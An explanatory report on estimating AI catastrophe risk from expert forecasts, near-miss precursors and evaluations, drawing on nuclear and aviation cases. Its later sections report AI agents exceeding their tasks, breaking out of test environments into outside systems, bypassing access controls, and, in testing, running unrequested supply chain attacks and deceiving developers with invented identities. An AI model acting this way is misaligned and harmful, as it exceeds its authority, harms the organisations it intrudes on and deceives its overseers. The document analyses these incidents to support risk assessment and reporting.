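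Readers also cannot calculate the chance of at least one catastrophe from the 18 figures. It would be at least 85% if the risks were independent, but could be as low as 21.5% if they all happened together or not at all. Saeri and colleagues did not ask the experts for this probability, and they warn that the outcomes are likely to be correlated. They describe the estimates as summaries of belief rather than calibrated frequencies, and use 10% only as a convenient threshold for comparing risks.

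The sample may over-represent experts who are worried about these risks. Experts could nominate themselves, and each rated only the risks they knew about, which are probably the ones that worry them most. The catastrophe threshold also covers very different outcomes. An expert thinking of $100 billion in fraud losses and one thinking of a pandemic would both have put points in the top level.

In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert gave 0.3%. That median rose to 1.5% when the experts were asked to assume that an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

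They also asked how safeguards would change the risk. The median expert put it at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus. The median estimate was 0.4% if companies also kept their most capable models proprietary and hard to misuse, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Answers like these can help a government compare measures even if all the probabilities are too high or too low by the same factor.

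Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. According to a summary of the study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. The experts' answers could therefore be read as implying a risk of 1.5%. Yet when the institute later put a similar question to another group of experts and superforecasters, the median was again 0.3%. The participants and some of the wording were different, but the result suggests that what experts say they would believe after a milestone may differ from what experts believe once it has passed.

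### How good the forecasts have been

Nuclear engineers have used expert estimates for decades and have been able to check some of them. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure. Its analysts relied on judgement where they had little data on pumps, valves and other parts. Those parts stayed in use, so later engineers could compare many of the judgements with actual failure data.

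The study's overall result, about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, was harder to check. In 1979 part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. US power reactors had run for fewer than 1,000 reactor-years by then, so the estimate implied less than a 5% chance of such an accident in that time. The accident does not refute the estimate, which came from an analysis of two other reactors, but it was evidence about the overall result, and nobody has similar evidence for an AI catastrophe.

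Forecasts of AI progress have been tested against results, and they have often been too low. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel how well the best model would do on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026). The institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

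The programming result is less precise than it looks because the set had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out below the report. GPT-5.2 had therefore solved five, which a model with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 62% could plausibly have done. The error on the virology test, where most participants were wrong by at least five years, is harder to explain by chance.

Forecasters have also erred in the other direction. Active Site, a non-profit, ran a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Some could use only the internet, while others also had language models from mid-2025. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people what share of each group would complete the three main tasks, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

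| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The actual difference between the groups was not statistically significant, and each percentage corresponds to only about four or five people. But even the superforecasters expected the models to double the success rate. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner, but there were only 17 of them, so the comparison between groups of forecasters is also uncertain.

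These results don't support raising every expert estimate about AI, because the errors went in both directions. Models passed difficult tests sooner than people expected, but helped novices with laboratory work less than expected. A forecast of biological risk depends on both judgements, and nobody knows whether the errors cancel out.

### Does skill carry over?

If the people who did best on short-term questions agreed about the long-term ones, an assessor might reasonably adopt their view. Parry and colleagues came close to testing for such agreement. They examined how the 15 respondents who had predicted the trial most accurately answered a question about a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

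The forecasters who were most accurate about the trial gave a median estimate of 0.18% for the outbreak, compared with 0.3% among all forecasters. The middle half of their estimates ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a 70-fold range, whereas the range for all forecasters was 200-fold. Their estimates were slightly lower and somewhat closer together, but they still disagreed greatly about the outbreak, even though the two questions are about the same subject and only a few years apart.

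The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a larger contest that brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts in 2022, also failed to identify a superior group. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025. However, the median AI expert had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster had put it at 0.38%. The groups' similar accuracy on the short-term questions gives no reason to prefer either estimate.

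Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, who helped build this field, warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies for long-term outcomes are hard to find. Geopolitical forecasters improve partly by repeatedly learning that they were wrong, but someone forecasting a catastrophe for 2100 will not get that feedback in time to use it.

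### The argument against using the numbers in policy

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore such forecasts when making decisions about existential risk. They start from a principle of legitimacy, that a government owes people a justification reasonable people could accept when it restricts what they may do, for example by limiting the release of open AI models. A probability does not justify a restriction by itself, so whoever relies on one must be able to explain where it came from.

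They see only three possible explanations. A forecaster can generalise from past cases, as car insurers do, but human extinction from AI has no suitable reference class. They concede that suitability is a matter of degree. An insurer's estimate might change by 20% if it used a different set of past drivers, and even a country's exit from the euro resembles other broken agreements. The cases people propose for AI, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

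A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that technological progress and government decisions follow no comparable law.

Without comparable frequency data, estimates of frontier AI risk have to rely on expert judgement. The middle half of the AI experts in the persuasion tournament put the risk of extinction between 0.25% and 12%, after months of trying to persuade one another. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found no quantitative models of how powerful AI would lead to disaster, only the kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

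Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record reveals very little about their skill with rare events. They imagine two forecasters who assess separate sets of events. Both always know the true probability, but one never gives a probability below 1%, and so can overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Using the logarithmic score, a common scoring method, an evaluator would need around 100 million forecasts to be reasonably sure that the better forecaster would score higher.

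Much of this difficulty comes from the setup of the example. If both forecasters answered the same questions, luck would affect them alike, and about 100,000 questions would be enough. If the evaluator used only questions that the better forecaster put below 1%, about 1,000 would be enough. Similarly, by the rule of three, if someone rates 300 independent events at 1% each and none of them happens, that person's estimates look too high. Evaluators could collect several hundred such questions, but they would still have to show that skill at those questions extends to AI catastrophes. The argument about track records therefore depends on the argument about reference classes.

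Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons why the numbers may be too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens, which encourages uncertain forecasters to choose the higher end of a range. Averaging the forecasts does not remove biases like these when most of the forecasters share them.

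The usual reply is that a government's decisions imply probabilities whether or not it states them. Suppose a rule would cost $1 billion and would remove the risk of an outbreak that would do $1 trillion of damage. If officials compare expected costs and reject the rule, they are acting as though the probability of the outbreak were below 0.1%, and if they adopt it, as though the probability were higher. Stating the probability at least lets other people challenge it.

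This reply shows that decisions imply probabilities, but it can't show that a panel of experts will supply good ones. The outbreak forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected are a fair test, because the definition of the outbreak included $1 trillion in damage. The middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%. That range includes the 0.1% threshold, so the forecasts would not settle whether to adopt the $1 billion rule. They would be more useful if the rule cost much less or much more. At least three-quarters of the estimates would support adopting it at $10 million, and at least three-quarters would support rejecting it at $100 billion.

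Narayanan and Kapoor give similar advice. They want policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and that help even if the risk is negligible. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. In a comment on AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that published the essay, Aryeh Englander objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it. He also argued that a policy should do well if the risk turns out to be high.

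The disagreement is partly political, and better elicitation would not resolve that part. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom, and for that reason they set aside the possibility that forecasts are too low. Someone who thinks that releasing a dangerous model also imposes a risk on people without their consent would put the burden elsewhere.

Their conclusion is also narrower than the title suggests. They object to extinction forecasts as a basis for public policy, but accept forecasts of economic effects or of progress on well-defined tests. They also don't object to companies using risk forecasts for their own decisions. An estimate that a model raises criminals' chance of writing working malware from 25% to 35% concerns something that happens often, and researchers could check it.

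### Single steps and whole catastrophes

Experts might therefore do better if analysts asked them about one step at a time. In the AI studies, Murray and colleagues' two groups differed by less than a factor of two on the chance of creating malware, while forecasters of a whole outbreak differed by a factor of 200. This comparison overstates the benefit of asking about a single step, because the malware experts had all received the same 25% baseline. Those who thought AI would help had to answer between 25% and 100%, so their answers could differ by a factor of four at most.

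The laboratory trial is a better guide because it had a result. The median forecast for novices with language models was 27%, about five times too high, even though the question was narrow and concrete. But the trial gave forecasters a result they could use to correct their estimates. When 65 of them took a second survey after learning the result, their median forecast for a repeat of the trial with 2026 models was 7%, and half of all answers lay between 6% and 7.5%. These forecasts could also be wrong, given how quickly models have overtaken other forecasts, but another trial would test them.

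Modest errors can become large when a catastrophe requires several steps, because the probabilities of the steps are multiplied together. If experts overestimate each of five probabilities by a factor of two, the product will be 32 times too high. Some errors may cancel if experts overestimate one step and underestimate another. This is less likely if the experts share a mistaken view of what the model can do, since that view will affect their estimates for every step in which attackers use the model.

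The trial's result also changed the forecasters' views of the whole catastrophe much less than their views of the laboratory step. Of the 65 forecasters, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When the forecasters imagined a future trial in which a quarter of the novices with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without, the median rose to 0.7%. These estimates reflect their judgement of how novices' laboratory skill translates into the risk of an epidemic, which a trial that measures only laboratory skill cannot test.

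## Near misses and lesser incidents as a substitute

Counting near misses leaves a similar gap between what an analyst can measure and the catastrophe itself. A proxy event is a lesser, observable event that an analyst uses to estimate the likelihood of a worse one. A precursor is a proxy event that completes part of the causal chain leading to the accident, as when two aircraft pass within a few hundred feet of each other. Precursors are usually far more common than accidents, so a few years of records may be enough to calculate their frequency. The analyst then needs one more number:

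accident rate = precursor rate × probability of an accident given the precursor

Suppose that an aircraft or vehicle wrongly enters an active runway once in 100,000 operations, and that one such incursion in 1,000 ends in a collision. The collision rate is 10^-5 × 10^-3, or 10^-8 per operation. (Both figures are invented.)

The first factor comes from counting precursors. The second depends on which defences remain between the precursor and the accident, how often each one fails, and whether they tend to fail together, so an analyst can't work it out without knowing the causal chain.

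FAA Order 8040.4C lets risk teams reason this way. If a hazard has led to runway incursions, losses of separation or other narrow escapes, a team can use them to predict effects at every level of severity, including accidents that have not happened. The team must find the second factor itself.

### Finding the second factor

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has calculated this factor for reactor incidents since 1979, in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. When equipment fails at a plant, analysts mark it as failed in a risk model of that plant and recalculate the probability of damage to the reactor core. They class the incident as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a cavity almost through the lid of the reactor vessel.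 The NRC estimated that this had added about 6 in 1,000 to the probability of core damage.

Because each incident has its own probability p, the analysts can add them up instead of using one average:

accident rate ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) ÷ exposure

Three precursors with probabilities of 10^-2, 10^-3 and 10^-4 in 100 reactor-years would give a frequency of 1.1 × 10^-4 per reactor-year. The worst incident contributes 90% of that total, so missing it would lower the estimate much more than missing the other two.

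Minarick and Kukielka applied the method to the years 1969 to 1979 in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (1982). They estimated one severe accident in roughly 220 to 590 reactor-years, while the *Reactor Safety Study* had estimated one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The nuclear industry's safety institute thought the new figure was far too high. The incidents were on record, so the argument was mostly about how likely it was that the remaining equipment and operators would also have failed.

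ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024) describes a simpler tool for airlines. After an event, a safety analyst asks what the most credible outcome would have been if it had escalated into an accident, and how effective the remaining barriers were. A four-by-four matrix converts the two answers into a score from 1 to 2,500. In the standard version, an event that could credibly have ended in catastrophe scores 50 if the remaining barriers were effective and 2,500 if they were not.

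An airline can use the scores to decide which events to investigate first, and can add them up to see whether its risk seems to be rising. The scores are weights, though, so a total of 5,000 doesn't convert into crashes per million flights. Scoring an event also requires a model of the barriers, and the method treats accidents as a linear chain of failures. ICAO notes that the method's designers did not intend it for use outside aviation.

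### Why there is no standard ratio

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, wrote in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that out of 330 similar workplace accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. If this ratio held everywhere, an analyst could estimate the number of major injuries by dividing the number of harmless accidents by 300, without studying any causes.

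Later counts gave different ratios. In 1969 Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accident reports and found 600 harmless incidents for each serious injury, twice Heinrich's figure. Fred Manuele pointed out in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that nobody can check the original ratio because Heinrich's files have not been found.

A more serious problem is that minor and major accidents can have different causes. In 2005 a tower at BP's refinery in Texas City overflowed, and the resulting explosion killed 15 workers. The rate of personal injuries there, such as cuts and falls, had been improving, and the panel that reviewed BP's safety concluded that managers had mistaken this for evidence that the chemical processes were under control.

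Airline records don't support a fixed ratio either. In *Passenger-Mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Barnett and Wang found that major US airlines with more non-fatal incidents had, if anything, slightly lower passenger death rates. A fixed ratio would imply higher ones. Fatal crashes are too rare for the comparison to prove much, though, and a careful airline may report more of its incidents.

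Heinrich's idea is more plausible for events that share a cause and differ only in luck. Two aircraft that miss each other by 200 feet could have collided if the timing had been slightly different.

### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 a US Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River as the jet came in to land at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport. All 67 people aboard the two aircraft died. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) includes radar-based counts of how often airliners and helicopters came close to each other near the airport between October 2021 and December 2024. Airliners made 944,179 takeoffs and landings there in those 39 months.

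| Separation less than | Encounters | Share of operations | One in every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 | 1.6% | 62 operations |
| 600 feet sideways and 400 feet vertically | 210 | 0.022% | 4,500 operations |
| 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 85 | 0.009% | 11,100 operations |

The 15,214 include the encounters in the other two rows. (The NTSB prints 0.004% for the last row, but 85 divided by 944,179 is 0.009%.)

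These counts supply the first factor. It is tempting to take the second from the same records. None of the 85 closest encounters was a collision, so by the rule of three, the probability that such an encounter ends in one could be as high as 3 ÷ 85, or 3.5%. Multiplying the two factors gives an upper bound on the collision rate:

(85 ÷ 944,179) × (3 ÷ 85) = 3 ÷ 944,179 ≈ 3.2 × 10^-6 per operation

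The 85 cancels out, so an analyst could get the same bound from the number of operations without counting the close encounters. Counting precursors improves the upper bound only if the analyst has other evidence about the second factor.

For aircraft, geometry is one such source. A regional jet and a helicopter of these sizes touch if their centres pass within about 65 feet of each other sideways and 20 feet vertically. If every position within the limits of 1,500 and 200 feet were equally likely, and nobody steered away, the probability of a collision in each encounter would be:

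(65 ÷ 1,500) × (20 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.4%

With 85 encounters, that makes about 0.37 expected collisions in 39 months, or about one every nine years. The rate is roughly 4 × 10^-7 per operation, 400 times the upper limit of "extremely improbable" on the ATO's scale.

This estimate is crude. Pilots steer away when they see another aircraft, which would make the estimate too high. It could also be too low if the routes tended to bring the aircraft to the same height at the same place. Even if the true rate were a tenth of this estimate, it would still be 40 times that limit, so the FAA could have justified moving the helicopter route without knowing the exact rate.

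### Why the data did not prompt action

Before the collision, the FAA had not used its radar data to track close encounters or helicopters flying above the maximum height for their route. A separate automated system flagged 874 possible problems around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. FAA staff reviewed them mainly to see whether anyone had broken a rule and classed none as a near collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period.

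Many of the 15,214 encounters were also routine operations within the rules, because controllers there often let helicopter pilots take responsibility for keeping clear of airliners by eye. The radar counts don't show which encounters these were.

Washington did not stand out on one common warning sign. Airliners carry equipment that tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision looks imminent. Flights near the airport received 13.9 of these instructions per 10,000 flights, against a national average of 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. However, the equipment does not give these instructions below about 900 feet, and the two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. Comparing airports by these instructions would therefore have given an analyst little information about the part of the approach where the danger was greatest.

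The two operators knew even less. The airline had a working safety management system but no access to the FAA's data on how close aircraft came to each other. The Army had no programme for monitoring its helicopters' flight data, and its pilots had filed no near-miss reports for the area. The investigators later examined 13 months of radar data and found that half of the helicopter flights on the stretch of route where the collision happened had exceeded the height limit at least once.

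Controllers at the tower had recognised the danger without needing a collision rate, but they had no authority to change the route. After a near collision in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or closing that part of the route. When that failed, they asked the FAA to mark the dangerous spots on the helicopter chart, but the agency refused because its chart specification reserved "hotspots" for places on the ground.

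The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the position of the helicopter route and the FAA's failure to review the available data among the causes of the collision. It recommends that the FAA define a close encounter objectively, publish a database of these encounters, and notify the operators involved soon after each one. Several helicopter crews had triggered alarms in airliners without ever finding out, and one operator changed its procedures after learning that its crews had done so.

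### What AI agents did in 2026

The nearest equivalents for frontier AI are cases where AI agents have broken into computer systems without authorisation. In July 2026, OpenAI agents left the test environment where the company was evaluating their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

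Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Meta and Google have disclosed breaches too. In September OpenAI apologised to Australia because its agents had accessed four government websites. One agent had bypassed controls on a portal for Medicare statistics and opened non-public files, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its agents reached anyone's medical or criminal records.

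On 15 October, India's cybersecurity agency, Cert-In, announced that several AI developers had told it about agents that went beyond their assigned tasks and read business records, including personal data, at Indian organisations. Aryan's *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* reports that none of those organisations had noticed. An unnamed official later said that the models belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*. The official described the damage as relatively limited.

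Nobody has published how many agent runs the developers carried out during the months when these incidents occurred, so a reader can't tell whether intrusions are becoming more common per run or there are just more runs. It is also unclear how to count the incidents. The Hugging Face attack could count as one event or as 700, but the agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files, so treating them as 700 independent failures would badly overstate the evidence.

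The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has provided a rare count with a denominator. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 15% if the runs were independent. An analyst could compare this rate with a later model's under the same conditions. Applying it to ordinary use would require evidence that ordinary tasks present the same incentives and obstacles as the tests. The category "unsanctioned" also covers actions of very different seriousness.

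### Precursors of what?

The intrusions described above all involve computer systems. They could be precursors of a very destructive cyberattack or a loss of human control over AI, but they have no obvious bearing on the likelihood of a biological attack, which would depend on different skills, materials and people.

For a cyberattack, the missing steps are fairly familiar. Someone has to want to cause the damage, reach a system that matters, and defeat the backups and repair crews that would limit the harm. Criminals already have the motive. Besides the developers' disclosures, Cert-In found criminal campaigns in which AI agents attacked Indian companies for money. It also found that the time from break-in to damage had fallen from days to a few hours. In September, Spain's data protection agency was investigating a reported breach in which an AI agent allegedly logged in, found a weakness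 and reached personal data (Townsend, 2026, *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*).

If investigators recorded the losses from many such attacks, analysts could measure how quickly the frequency of attacks falls as losses grow, and use that curve as a starting point for estimating how often larger attacks would occur. The estimates would still depend on the shape of the curve beyond the largest attack on record, as they do for aircraft height errors.

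Loss of control is harder because people disagree about the chain of events that leads to it. In one version, an agent exceeds its task, gets past the barriers around it, goes unnoticed, keeps its access when people try to remove it, and does irreversible harm. In the Indian cases, agents completed the first three steps. The public accounts do not describe an agent keeping its access after a developer tried to stop it.

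Suppose there are ten such incidents a year. One analyst gives each of the last two steps a 10% chance, so one incident in 100 ends in catastrophe. Another gives them chances of 1% and 0.1%, so one incident in 100,000 does. The first analyst expects a catastrophe every ten years on average, and the second expects one every 10,000 years. Twenty incidents without a catastrophe would be little help in deciding between them, because even the first analyst's estimate implies an 82% chance of that result.

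The incidents might also belong to a different chain of events. If the agents at Hugging Face were only trying to do well on a test, they may not have tended to resist being switched off, and counting such events could be as misleading as counting cuts and falls at a refinery. Someone more worried would answer that an agent willing to break into a company for a better score might also evade its operators if shutdown would lower that score. Neither view follows from the incidents alone. The underlying difficulty, according to Jackson and colleagues, is that classical risk assessment assumes analysts can broadly identify in advance how a system may fail. That assumption doesn't hold well for AI models that work in open-ended environments.

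The second factor will also shift as models and defences change. The NRC, by contrast, could reuse a plant's risk model for years because its pumps and valves stayed the same.

The incidents do provide good evidence about particular controls. Before July, an assessor might have assumed that a test environment would almost certainly contain its agents. After several breaches at more than one company, that assumption needs new evidence. A developer can repair the environment without knowing the probability of a catastrophe, much as the FAA could have moved the helicopter route.

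### Who notices, and who has to report

Public databases of AI incidents rely mostly on news coverage. Volunteers and editors compile the AI Incident Database from published reports, while the OECD runs a monitor that finds incidents in the news automatically. Both can show developers what has gone wrong elsewhere, but their incident counts have the same weaknesses as voluntary pilot reports when used to calculate a rate. They also mix harms as different as fake videos and car crashes, few of which are steps towards a catastrophe.

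New laws require developers to report some incidents directly to governments. The deadlines all run from when the developer learns of the incident.

| Rules | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
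| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents | 72 hours |

These rules should capture most of the worst events, but they were not designed to count near misses. Most of the critical safety incidents listed in SB 53 are events that have killed or injured someone, or in which a catastrophic risk has already caused harm. The list also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent reading a stranger's business records and doing nothing else would not obviously qualify. None of the three rules requires developers to report how many hours their agents ran, so even complete reports would not yield an incident rate.

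A deadline that starts at discovery also doesn't make discovery happen sooner. Anthropic's July disclosure covered tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The Medicare intrusion came to light only after OpenAI's agents had written files inside the system. Hugging Face, by contrast, detected the attack on its systems itself and announced it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible.

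Hugging Face seems to have been unusual in noticing its intrusion. The three organisations in Anthropic's case did not notice theirs, and neither did those in India. iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* observes that governments therefore depend on AI companies to report their own agents. Suppose developers reviewed their logs and found ten intrusions, none of which the victims had noticed. A victim's chance of noticing could then be anywhere from zero to about 26%. If another developer never reviewed its logs and its agents broke into 100 similar organisations, at least 74 of the intrusions would probably stay hidden.

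In Washington, radar had recorded every encounter whether or not a pilot reported it, so investigators could count them later. An AI developer could similarly record all its agents' actions on outside systems and search the records for a fixed list of events, such as any entry into a system without its owner's permission. Developers could follow the NTSB's recommendations to the FAA with little change, by agreeing on a shared definition, publishing a count and promptly notifying the organisation affected. They would then have a usable first factor for their own services, and victims could fix the weakness before another agent found it.

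## Evaluation results as a substitute

Records of what agents have done come too late for a developer deciding whether to release a new model. Evaluation results are available before release, and they have a denominator because testers know how many times they ran each test. If a model does something dangerous in five out of 100 runs, testers can calculate a rate of 5%, much as an airline would. But that rate describes the model's behavior in the test, and an assessor still has to work out what it implies about real-world use.

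Different kinds of evaluation estimate different quantities. A capability test estimates the chance that a model can complete a task when told to, with a given set of tools and a given budget. An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who don't, to estimate how much the model raises the chance of success. A behavioural test estimates how often the model does something harmful without being asked, in a situation that gives it the opportunity.

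These probabilities can differ greatly for the same model. A model may be able to break into a company's network but never do so unless told to. It may also be able to describe every step of a laboratory procedure correctly and still be of little use to a beginner who lacks the manual skill to carry it out.

### Breaking into a simulated company

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which represents a small, weakly defended company. AISI then built harder ranges. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest of them.

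Zero Energy represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate corporate, management and research networks, with signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on its machines, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI did not plant a route through these defences. Each model started with no login credentials and no guidance beyond its objective, which was to recover a scrambled form of the password for the research network's main administrator account.

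| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run, as Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, explains.

Twelve runs are enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve this range, since even one success would have shown that. They are less informative about how reliably it can do so, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would still have a 5% chance of solving all 12.

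The model's success rate against a typical company is harder to estimate, and could be higher or lower than its rate on the range. The task on the range was easier because AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a router fault let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking through the outer ones. But many real networks are worse protected than Zero Energy, as Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre noted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

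AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. That would take an uplift trial.

### Helping beginners in a laboratory

In the Active Site uplift trial, whose results most forecasters failed to predict, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned the 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so any difference larger than chance would produce is probably due to the models. The internet-only group also provides a baseline, which records of past attacks may not provide.

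Four of the 77 people with language models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points lower with the models to 7 points higher.

Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of the individual tasks and estimated that the models made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have cut the chance of success by about a quarter, or more than doubled it. Because the researchers chose this analysis after the trial, the estimate is better treated as a reason to run another trial than as a finding.

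A larger trial would narrow the interval but would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 5% to 10%, researchers would need about 435 people in each group, or nearly six times as many as took part. Trials are also slow compared with model development. An eight-week trial lasts longer than the typical leading model stays at the top of Epoch AI's index.

So the trial is evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on beginners. It provides much less evidence about a small effect, and almost none about trained biologists or the models of late 2026.

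### Attacking without being asked

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra's behaviour before its public release, using a simulated internet and software projects. It was looking for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. AISI had already seen agents take unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 runs on the live internet.

Astra completed an unrequested supply chain attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed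 an attack.

Astra often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The older models never asked. A different reply might have produced a different rate, so the 29.2% partly reflects how AISI wrote the simulation.

OpenAI's own tests produced the opposite ranking, and OpenAI concluded that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. In one large simulation, OpenAI recorded 34 serious flags for Astra in 54,218 tasks and 73 for Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Astra's rate was about one flag per 1,600 tasks. If Sol attempted the same number of tasks, chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

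Both rankings can be correct because the tests put the models in different situations. A model might behave better than its predecessor across thousands of varied tasks and worse in one unusual situation. To calculate how often it will misbehave in ordinary use, an assessor has to know how common each situation is:

overall rate = sum of (share of tasks in each situation × rate of misbehaviour in that situation)

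If one real task in 100,000 resembled AISI's simulation, then at the rates AISI measured, Astra would complete about three supply chain attacks per million tasks from this situation alone, and Sol about 0.6. If the share were one in 1,000, both figures would be 100 times higher. Nobody has published the actual share, whereas an airline can usually look up how many hours it flew in the relevant conditions.

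### The parts of likelihood that tests leave out

For deliberate attacks, Murray and colleagues divide risk into four factors: how many people or groups carry out a type of attack, how many times a year each tries, how likely they are to succeed at each stage, and how much damage a successful attack does. Tests mainly inform the chance of success. The table extends the idea to harm that an AI agent causes without being asked to.

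| What matters | Deliberate attack | Agent acting unasked |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunities | Attackers and attempts: no test | Risky situations met in real use: no test |
| Whether the attack begins | The attacker intends it | Behavioural tests |
| Whether it can succeed | Capability tests and uplift trials, in test conditions | Capability tests, in test conditions |
| How real defenders respond | No direct test | No direct test |
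| How much damage follows | No direct test | No direct test |

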